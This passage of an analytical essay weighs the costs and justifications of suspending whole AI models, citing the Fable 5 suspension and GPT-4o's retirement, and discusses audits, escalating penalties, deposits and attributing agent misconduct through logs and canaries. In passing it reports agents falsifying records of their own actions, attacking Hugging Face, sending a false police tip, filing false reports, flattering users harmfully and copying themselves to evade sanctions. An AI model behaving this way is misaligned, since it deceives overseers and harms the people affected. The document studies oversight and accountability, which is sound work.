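No one seems to have published an estimate of the customers' losses. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. That is presumably the number who could use it, and few can have come to depend on it in three days.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes India as Anthropic's second-largest market. Companies there had only begun to experiment with Fable, but Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, still thought the shutdown had done serious damage. He told Business Standard that it broke the assumption that the best technology "stays available to anyone who licenses it" (*Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*). A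 business that stops trusting a supplier may pay for backups for years after the suspension ends.

Security teams may have lost more than ordinary users. Mythos's partners were using it to repair software that critical services depend on, and they went without it for two weeks or more. The open letter complained that the government was taking the best tools away from defenders. If that is right, some flaws stayed unrepaired for longer because of a suspension meant to prevent cyberattacks.

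Subscribers got part of their loss back. Anthropic had included Fable in several paid plans for a limited time, and TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reports that Anthropic offered it again after its return, but for a shorter time. The new offer was due to end on 7 July, but it ran until 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Tech Jacks Solutions, relying on users and press coverage, mentions partial refunds for people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and canceled by 20 June. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed these refunds.

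Some of the disruption continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so programmers who never exploited the weakness are still affected.

Most customers had an alternative the same night. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Beijing company Zhipu launched its new model a day after the shutdown. *Investor and Informant* (aicentral) says another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K2.7-Code on the same day. Both companies published their models' weights, so customers who download the models can keep running them whatever a government orders. For many of Fable's users, the loss was therefore the difference between Fable and the next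 best model, plus the trouble of switching.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

People can also become so attached to one model that an equally capable replacement won't make up for losing it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

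On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered more of what its users wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had about 800 million users, that was roughly 800,000 people. The percentage probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. OpenAI kept the model available to other companies' software, so businesses that had built products on it did not have to replace it at once.

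The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which was known for trying to please its users. Others said this tendency had harmed them or their relatives. In November 2025, users and bereaved families filed seven lawsuits in California, alleging that GPT-4o had reinforced delusions and, in four of the cases, contributed to a suicide. OpenAI did not mention these allegations when it announced the retirement.

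The same warmth that some users valued may have been dangerous for others. This makes it hard to measure how much users lose when a model is withdrawn, because wanting to keep using it doesn't prove that it does them good. But withdrawing the model takes it from everyone, including people who had used it unharmed.

No one, including OpenAI, presented the retirement as a penalty, and its users had 15 days to prepare, while Fable's users had no warning. The reversal in August suggests that paying customers can sometimes get a developer to change a decision, which is much harder when a government has ordered the suspension.

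### Who pays for a ban, a throttle or a retirement

The harm a whole-model penalty does to people who did nothing wrong depends on how quickly it takes effect and which of them can find a substitute. The table lists the effects one would normally expect.

| | Users | Deployers | Developer | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Lose access at once | Their products stop or get worse until they switch models | Loses sales, except to customers who move to its other models | Gain customers |
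| Throttle | Wait longer or get fewer answers | Run short if they need a lot of capacity and have no guarantee of it | Keeps some sales and chooses whom to serve first | Gain the work the developer can't take |
| Retirement | Lose a model they may prefer, usually after notice | Pay to test a replacement and move to it | Loses little if customers accept the replacement | Gain customers who dislike the replacement |

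Throttling a model may hurt small customers almost as much as banning it, even though it seems the mildest of these penalties. Suppose a model handles 100 million requests a day, 40 million from large companies with guaranteed capacity and 60 million from everyone else. If a regulator halves the total and the developer honors its guarantees, the large companies keep all 40 million. That leaves 10 million for everyone else, a sixth of what they had.

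A ban can also hurt a developer less than its customers expect, or the developer can suffer for other reasons. 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* cites figures from Ramp, a payments company that tracks spending by 70,000 American companies. Fable's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools stopped growing at 11%, which the report attributes mainly to Fable's high price. Sales did not speed up as hoped after the dispute ended, but the suspension does not explain all of this.

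A suspension also benefits rivals that did nothing to earn it. Zhipu's shares closed up 33% on the Monday after the shutdown. The prospect of such gains could tempt a company to report a competitor's weaknesses in the hope of a ban, as agents in Ye and Steinhardt's advertising game did by filing false reports. Amazon sells models that compete with Anthropic's, but it had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and there is no evidence that it wanted Fable banned. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told the Treasury secretary he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models.

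The order could also affect rival developers. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) called it "a de-facto licensing regime", and Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

Small deployers with one supplier usually lose the most relative to their size, even if they have planned sensibly. Suppose it costs $30,000 a year to keep a second supplier's model tested and ready, and there is a 10% chance each year of an 18-day suspension. A start-up that takes in $2,000 a day would lose $36,000 if its product stopped working for 18 days, or $3,600 a year on average, so the backup isn't worth buying. A company that takes in $200,000 a day could lose $3.6 million, or $360,000 a year on average, so it buys the backup.

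After the suspension, the large company switches models within hours. The start-up loses 5% of its revenue for the year and perhaps some of its customers permanently. It might switch in less than 18 days, but it would have to test the replacement while its product was down. Start-ups are also the deployers least able to negotiate compensation in advance.

### How much harm a suspension must prevent

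Suppose 10 million people use a model that is worth $0.50 a day more to each of them than the next best one. Taking it offline for 18 days costs them 10 million × $0.50 × 18 = $90 million. With these invented figures, the suspension must avert more than $90 million of harm to be worthwhile, counting harm from any later offenses it deters.

The harm a suspension would prevent is usually uncertain, so it must be larger to justify the suspension. If the suspension lowers the chance of a major cyberattack by one percentage point, it breaks even only if the attack would do $9 billion of damage. If attackers can use another model almost as easily, the suspension might lower the chance by a tenth of a point, and the break-even damage rises to $90 billion. This is why it mattered so much whether other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers.

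The calculation should also include the loss to defenders. If keeping the model from attackers lowers the chance of an attack by one point, but unpatched software raises it by 0.4 points, the net reduction is 0.6 points and the break-even damage rises to $15 billion. But a suspension that cut the chance of a $9 billion attack by ten points would avert $900 million of harm on average, ten times what it cost the users. Losses of this size are easily justified when a model is unusually dangerous and its users have no other way to be safe.

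The developer's lost revenue should not simply be added to the $90 million. If customers spend the same money with a rival, the rival gains much of what the developer loses, and society loses only the difference in value.

An average of $0.50 can also include very large individual losses. The total would be the same if 9.9 million people lost $0.10 a day and the other 100,000 lost $40.10. Over 18 days, each person in the smaller group would lose about $720, which might be trivial for a bank but serious for a freelance programmer. Dollar figures leave out much of what GPT-4o's users said they valued about it.

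### Are the users being punished?

Users of a banned model, like the innocent members of a punished group, suffer for something they didn't do. Their complaint is in some ways stronger than those members' complaint. A villager in an English tithing could help catch the suspect, and a woman in a lending group could choose her partners. Someone who uses a model to write letters doesn't know the offending instance exists and couldn't do anything about it if she did. Levinson's defense of collective penalties, that group members can control the wrongdoer, doesn't apply to her. Miceli and Segerson's formula for the cost of wrongful punishment would leave out her loss unless someone added customers to the group.

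The Fable order raised a further problem because it singled out people by nationality rather than by anything they had done. It treated every foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as a possible route to a hostile government. Americans then lost access too, because nobody could quickly tell them apart from foreigners.

A product recall also burdens blameless people, but hardly anyone would say it punishes them. If a carmaker recalls a car with faulty brakes, the owner may have to do without it for a week. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment, unlike other penalties, expresses condemnation, and a recall expresses none toward the owner. Her inconvenience is a side effect of making the car safe. The same is true of users who lose a model while its developer repairs a dangerous fault.

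This is a good reply when a suspension is meant to stop harm or repair a fault. Users can still ask whether the danger was real and whether the suspension lasted longer than necessary, as Fable's users did, but they can't fairly say they were punished.

The comparison is much less convincing when the purpose is to deter the developer. A suspension reduces the developer's revenue only by stopping customers from using what they would have paid for, so it puts pressure on the developer through their loss. It would also have to continue after the fault was fixed. A carmaker that had repaired every car would have no excuse for keeping them another month as a deterrent, and its customers would be right to object if a regulator ordered it to.

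In practice, recalls also burden customers less than suspending a model does. American carmakers must normally repair safety defects for free, and owners can keep driving most recalled cars until the repair. A developer could do something similar by refunding subscribers and paying deployers' switching costs. That would answer much of the complaint about fairness and increase the developer's losses without adding to its customers' losses.

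The model's other instances might also have a complaint, but only if AI systems have interests of their own, which is unresolved. Even then, it is hard to say what an instance would lose. One that finished its task before the ban loses no running time, and one that never starts doesn't exist to lose anything. An instance that the ban interrupts has a better claim, though perhaps only to a few more minutes of work. If the interests belong to the model as a whole, a long ban could matter more, and deleting the weights would matter most.

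An instance might be wronged without losing anything if people blamed it for what another copy had done, much as a court would wrong an innocent twin by declaring him guilty even if it imposed no sentence. Whether an AI instance can be wronged in this way is speculative, but the users who lose a model certainly have interests, and most of them have done nothing to deserve the loss.

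## When is a whole-model suspension warranted, and what narrower penalties could replace it?

Most people who lose access to a suspended model did nothing wrong, so whoever suspends it needs a good reason to think its other instances are dangerous too. One offense is weak evidence of that, because the cause may be a fault in the weights, which every instance shares, or something specific to one deployment, such as a badly written instruction or a permission the agent didn't need.

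### What one offense shows about the other instances

Suppose investigators think a fault is equally likely to be shared by all instances of a model or confined to one deployment. If it is shared, every instance commits an offense about once in 10,000 tasks. If it is confined, instances in that deployment offend at the same rate and instances elsewhere never do. An offense in that deployment is equally likely in either case, so after one occurs, the chance of a shared fault is still 50%.

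The investigators can learn much more from other deployments. Suppose they audit 50,000 tasks there and find no offenses. A shared fault would have produced about five, and the chance that it would produce none is (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.67%. If the fault were peculiar to the original deployment, the audit would be certain to find none. The chance of a shared fault therefore falls to 0.0067/(1 + 0.0067), or about 0.7%. Finding even one offense would have ruled out a fault peculiar to the original deployment.

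Whether the model should stay online during the audit depends on how much harm an offense does. Suppose 10 million people each give the model one task a day, and losing access costs each of them $0.50 a day. A suspension would cost users $5 million a day, while a shared fault would cause 1,000 offenses a day. The table shows how harmful each offense must be for a suspension to break even.

| Clean tasks audited in other deployments | Chance that the fault is shared | Break-even harm per offense |
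|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | 27% | $19,000 |
| 20,000 | 12% | $42,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | $750,000 |

If a typical offense does $15,000 of harm, the developer should take the model offline at once and restore it after an audit of 10,000 clean tasks. If the audit finds that the fault is shared, the break-even harm falls to $5,000, and the model should stay offline until the developer repairs it. An offense that does $10 million of harm would justify a longer audit of about 76,000 clean tasks.

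The audit can use records of past work. A model this busy completes 50,000 tasks in about seven minutes, so the suspension need last only as long as it takes to read the records. One offense can therefore justify a short suspension, but a long suspension requires evidence that the fault is both serious and shared across instances.

A clean audit is less reassuring if reviewers miss offenses. If they catch only half, 50,000 apparently clean tasks leave a 7.6% chance of a shared fault. Rare faults are also hard to rule out. If a shared fault caused one offense in 100,000 tasks, 50,000 clean tasks would leave a 38% chance of it, even if reviewers caught every offense.

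Investigators should also audit tasks like the one that went wrong, because a fault may be present in every instance but appear only when an agent has certain tools and an impossible assignment. OpenAI found that its agents behaved far better with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which suggests that such a fault partly caused the July attack. Investigators would learn little about this kind of fault from thousands of ordinary chats. If they find more offenses only in tasks like the one that went wrong, they can suspend the deployments that handle such tasks and leave the rest running.

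American agencies now recommend something similar. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get out of control. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and investigate whether those agents were involved. Developers should resume work only after checking that their safeguards work, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new safeguards would have caught it. The practices are mainly for companies that are training or testing agents, so a pause doesn't cut off customers.

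### Penalties short of a suspension

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it in many ways without taking it offline. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, lists limits on particular users, the number of requests, the model's capabilities and its permitted uses. It warns that a full shutdown is more likely than these limits to break customers' products. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on them. Developers may be much less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of products rely on.

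The narrowest response is to end the instance that misbehaved. This stops the harm with little effect on anyone else, but only if someone notices the offense while the instance is still running and the operator can stop that instance without stopping others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public documentation for 30 prominent agents, found a way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Ending an instance early probably deters little, since it was going to end anyway, though the threat could deter an instance whose goal is to finish its task.

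Suspending a deployment or a user's account puts pressure on the person who wrote the instructions and granted the permissions, and who, unlike the instance, will still be around next month. For this to work, the developer has to know which account was responsible and make it hard for the user to open another. The developer can check the identity of its own paying customers, but people who use the model through another company's product are harder to identify without that company's help.

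Removing a tool or capability makes sense when the offense depended on it. An agent that sent fraudulent emails can lose access to email and still summarize documents. For agents that collude, Idowu and colleagues suggest disabling their communication channels or shared memory. The restriction has to work even if the agent tries to get around it, so withholding the email password is safer than telling the agent not to send email. Training is weaker because it may steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. A restriction on every instance still burdens innocent users, as programmers found when Fable's new classifier began flagging their harmless requests.

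### Penalties that rise with repetition

Penalties can also start small and grow. Idowu and colleagues propose three levels of exclusion for agents on a shared platform. An offender first loses access to valuable transactions and comes under closer scrutiny. The platform can then remove the agent for a fixed period, and ban it permanently for repeated or severe offenses.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as irrigation systems. She found that institutions with sanctions of differing severity were more likely to manage these resources well (reported in Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggests that the same may be true of AI, though Ostrom's evidence comes from people.

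Suppose a deployment earns its operator $1,000 a day, each offense gains the operator $2,000, and the developer detects half of all offenses. The developer suspends the deployment for one day after the first detected offense, seven days after the second and 30 days after the third. The expected cost of an offense is therefore $500 at first, $3,500 after one detection and $15,000 after two. A dishonest operator would offend until the developer caught it once, then stop. An honest operator that made one mistake would lose only $1,000.

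Escalating penalties preserve marginal deterrence, because an operator that has already offended still has more to lose. Their weakness is that a first offense draws only a light penalty, so grave offenses should start further up the scale. The developer should also consider where repeat offenses happen. Three offenses in one deployment are a reason to suspend it for longer, while three in unrelated deployments suggest a shared fault, which is a reason to pause the whole model.

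Penalties can increase for repeat offenses only if the offender keeps the same identity. An instance usually doesn't last long enough to offend again after a penalty, so the developer has to record offenses by account or deployment. Leibo and colleagues warn that a longer-lived agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a developer might rename a suspended model. They suggest tying a substantial sum of money to each identity and putting an offender's new agents on probation.

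### Deposits, insurance and something to lose

A regulator could require developers or deployers to put down a deposit before running agents, and take part of it after each detected offense. Suppose each offense does $5,000 of harm and a quarter of offenses are detected. Taking $20,000 per detected offense would make the average penalty equal the harm, and a $200,000 deposit would cover ten penalties. Once the deposit ran out, the deployer would have to replenish it before running any agents. Customers could keep using the model while the deposit lasted, and victims could be compensated from it.

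Leibo and colleagues call a deposit for AI agents a "digital peculium", after the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable for the slave's dealings only up to the value of the fund. If liability for AI agents were limited to the deposit in the same way, it would deter poorly when an offense could do far more damage than the deposit covered. Insurance can cover larger losses, but it gives a deployer a reason to be careful only if the premium rises after an offense or the deployer pays part of each claim.

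They also consider giving agents assets. They argue that an agent that owns nothing has nothing to lose and so can't be deterred. They cite the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who use game theory to argue that AI systems with property and other private legal rights would respond to sanctions as people and companies do.

This argument is most plausible for the agents that Leibo and colleagues have in mind, which run for a long time, remember past dealings and may have no identifiable owner. One of their examples is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize when the owner is out of reach. Taking the agent's money would eventually incapacitate it, because it could no longer pay for its servers, even if the threat of losing the money had never affected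 its behavior. The threat would deter the agent only if it planned ahead and had goals that the money could help it achieve.

An ordinary instance has no use for money after its task, so a deposit in its name would not influence it unless it had been trained to avoid losing the deposit. The deposit can still influence the deployer who paid it, since for most current agents the party with something to lose is a person or company.

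Leibo and colleagues also describe a limited form of joint liability. The agent that did the harm would face the most severe sanction, the agents supervising it would face weaker ones, and fellow agents would go on probation if they had a duty to monitor it and failed to. This is much narrower than a whole-model penalty because it spares every instance that had no such duty. It would suit a team of agents on one platform, where members can see one another's work.

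### Finding out which instance did it

All of these narrower penalties depend on attribution, or establishing which instance performed an act and under whose instructions. The model's name doesn't identify the instance. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that a model hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, can show that several agents use the same release but can't tell them apart. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving every instance its own lasting identifier so that investigators can distinguish the acts of otherwise identical copies.

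Investigators also need a log of what the instance received and did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says it should include the instructions, any web pages or other material the model read, its written reasoning, and its actions and outputs. Each entry needs a time and identifiers for the user, the session and the model. Many systems don't distinguish between an agent and its user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that they often record an agent's action as the user's, and proposes credentials that identify both.

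Even when there is a good log, the victim may not know whom to ask for it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that the victim usually sees the harmful act but not the account behind it, while the company running the model has the account records but doesn't know which session did the harm. When agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source.

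Chocron and colleagues propose planting a "canary", a distinctive piece of text that the agent will read. If an agent is pestering a company's support desk, for example, the desk can reply with a made-up reference code. An authorized body, such as the police, then asks companies that run models to search their logs from a narrow period for the code. A match identifies the session and the account. In their tests, this almost always worked when the operator wasn't trying to hide. Some operators rewrite incoming text to remove such codes. For these cases, the researchers use signals in the content itself, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone, which the operator can't remove without making the agent worse at its task.

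The method works only if the agent is still active and reading new material. It also doesn't work for models that people run on their own machines, because no outside company has the logs.

Investigators often arrive too late to use a canary. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company executive, gives two examples. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would no longer have had the logs from either incident by then.

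Adoption is at an early stage. Only seven of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognize them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so websites could verify their source. Ten provided detailed records of their actions. The index relied on public documents, so some agents may have had better records than those documents showed, but outsiders could not count on having such records.

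Standards for identifying agents are also unfinished. In October 2026 NIST published ten principles, including that each agent should be traceable to whoever launched it and should leave a record it can't alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet them. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the problem came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

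Flanagan also asks how identifying agents will affect their users. A log that can prove an instance's misconduct may also contain a customer's medical questions or business plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that this makes logs a target for attackers, so companies have to protect them separately. The agents in OpenAI's July test sometimes falsified records of their own actions, which is another reason to keep logs where agents can't change them.

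### How to extort money with a group penalty

Anyone who can trigger a severe penalty can also threaten to trigger it. Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, studied penalties that a group imposes on one party, such as a boycott. Penalizing a group for one member's act is the reverse, but the danger of extortion is similar. One of their examples is a network of Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute. Guests were entitled to ask for refunds, but the hosts wrote scathing reviews of those who complained, which could make it harder for those guests to rent elsewhere.

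In the model, an employer deals with one worker after another. Each worker decides how hard to work, and the employer then decides what to pay him. Later workers can't see what the employer paid, but they hear the earlier worker's report and refuse to cooperate if it says the employer cheated. Suppose working hard costs a worker 30, the usual pay is 50, and a bad report would cost the employer 60 in lost future work. If workers report honestly, the employer pays 50 to avoid losing 60, and each worker comes out 20 ahead.

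But a worker could do nothing and threaten to report the employer unless she pays him 49. She would rather pay that than lose 60, and he keeps the whole 49. Every worker is tempted to do the same, so nobody works. Barron and Guo prove that cooperation collapses completely in their basic model. They don't expect every real worker to behave like this, but they think the danger is serious enough that organizations should plan for it.

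Their remedy is to investigate the worker making the threat. Suppose an investigation confirms a hard worker's effort 90% of the time and wrongly confirms an idle worker's effort 10% of the time, and others act on a worker's report only if the investigation confirms his effort. An idle worker's threat then costs the employer only 6 on average, so he can't extort more than that. A hard worker's threat costs her 54, so he can still insist on being paid 50. Investigating whether the employer paid usually doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether the worker had earned the money.

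A whole-model penalty could give a user similar power over a developer. Suppose a 30-day suspension would cost the developer $300 million, and a user has found a way to provoke an instance into misconduct. If publicizing the misconduct has a 10% chance of getting the model suspended, a developer that cares only about its expected loss would pay up to $30 million to keep him quiet. If the usual penalty were to suspend the account that provoked the misconduct, he would have nothing to threaten the developer with.

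Barron and Guo's remedy suggests investigating the user's conduct before penalizing the model. Investigators have to check what the user asked for, what tools he supplied and whether he demanded money. Establishing that the instance misbehaved isn't enough, because in this case it did. If investigators recognized nine provocations in ten and refused to suspend the model for them, his threat would be worth $3 million instead of $30 million. Similarly, under the practices that the American agencies published in October, an agent's action doesn't count as a loss of control if an "adversarial source" directed it.

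An easily provoked model may still need repair, and people who test models and report their weaknesses in good faith should not be penalized. The investigation must also be independent of the developer. Barron and Guo point out that the target of a threat has a reason to fabricate evidence against the person making it. Since the developer usually holds the logs, it could make a victim look like a troublemaker.

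### When narrow penalties fail

Attribution will sometimes fail even with identifiers and logs. A criminal can spread a job across many accounts so that no single session looks suspicious, or run a downloaded model that leaves no record with its developer. Several agents may also produce a harmful result together without any one of them doing much wrong. Penalizing individuals is better than penalizing the group only when detection is good enough, which it may not be for these offenses.

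Narrow penalties also do little about a shared fault. Suppose the model in the earlier example runs in 1,000 deployments of equal size and commits 1,000 offenses a day. Suspending the deployment where the first offense was found would prevent about one offense a day. If the developer kept suspending deployments one at a time, the same fault would still harm people in the others. Fining each deployer would be slow and unfair, since none of them caused the fault and only the developer can correct it.

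A grave fault that an audit finds in unrelated deployments is a strong argument for pausing the whole model. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which attackers keep finding ways around a model's safeguards and obtain instructions for making a biological weapon. The company considers keeping the model available to a few trusted customers but decides against it because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts. It restores the service after strengthening and testing its defenses.

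Being unable to identify the responsible instance is a weaker argument for suspending the whole model, because investigators may still be able to narrow down which group it belongs to. If an unidentified instance did harm through a payment tool that 2% of deployments use, the developer can withdraw that tool without affecting the other 98%. This works only if the developer has already built a way to switch off one tool across many deployments.
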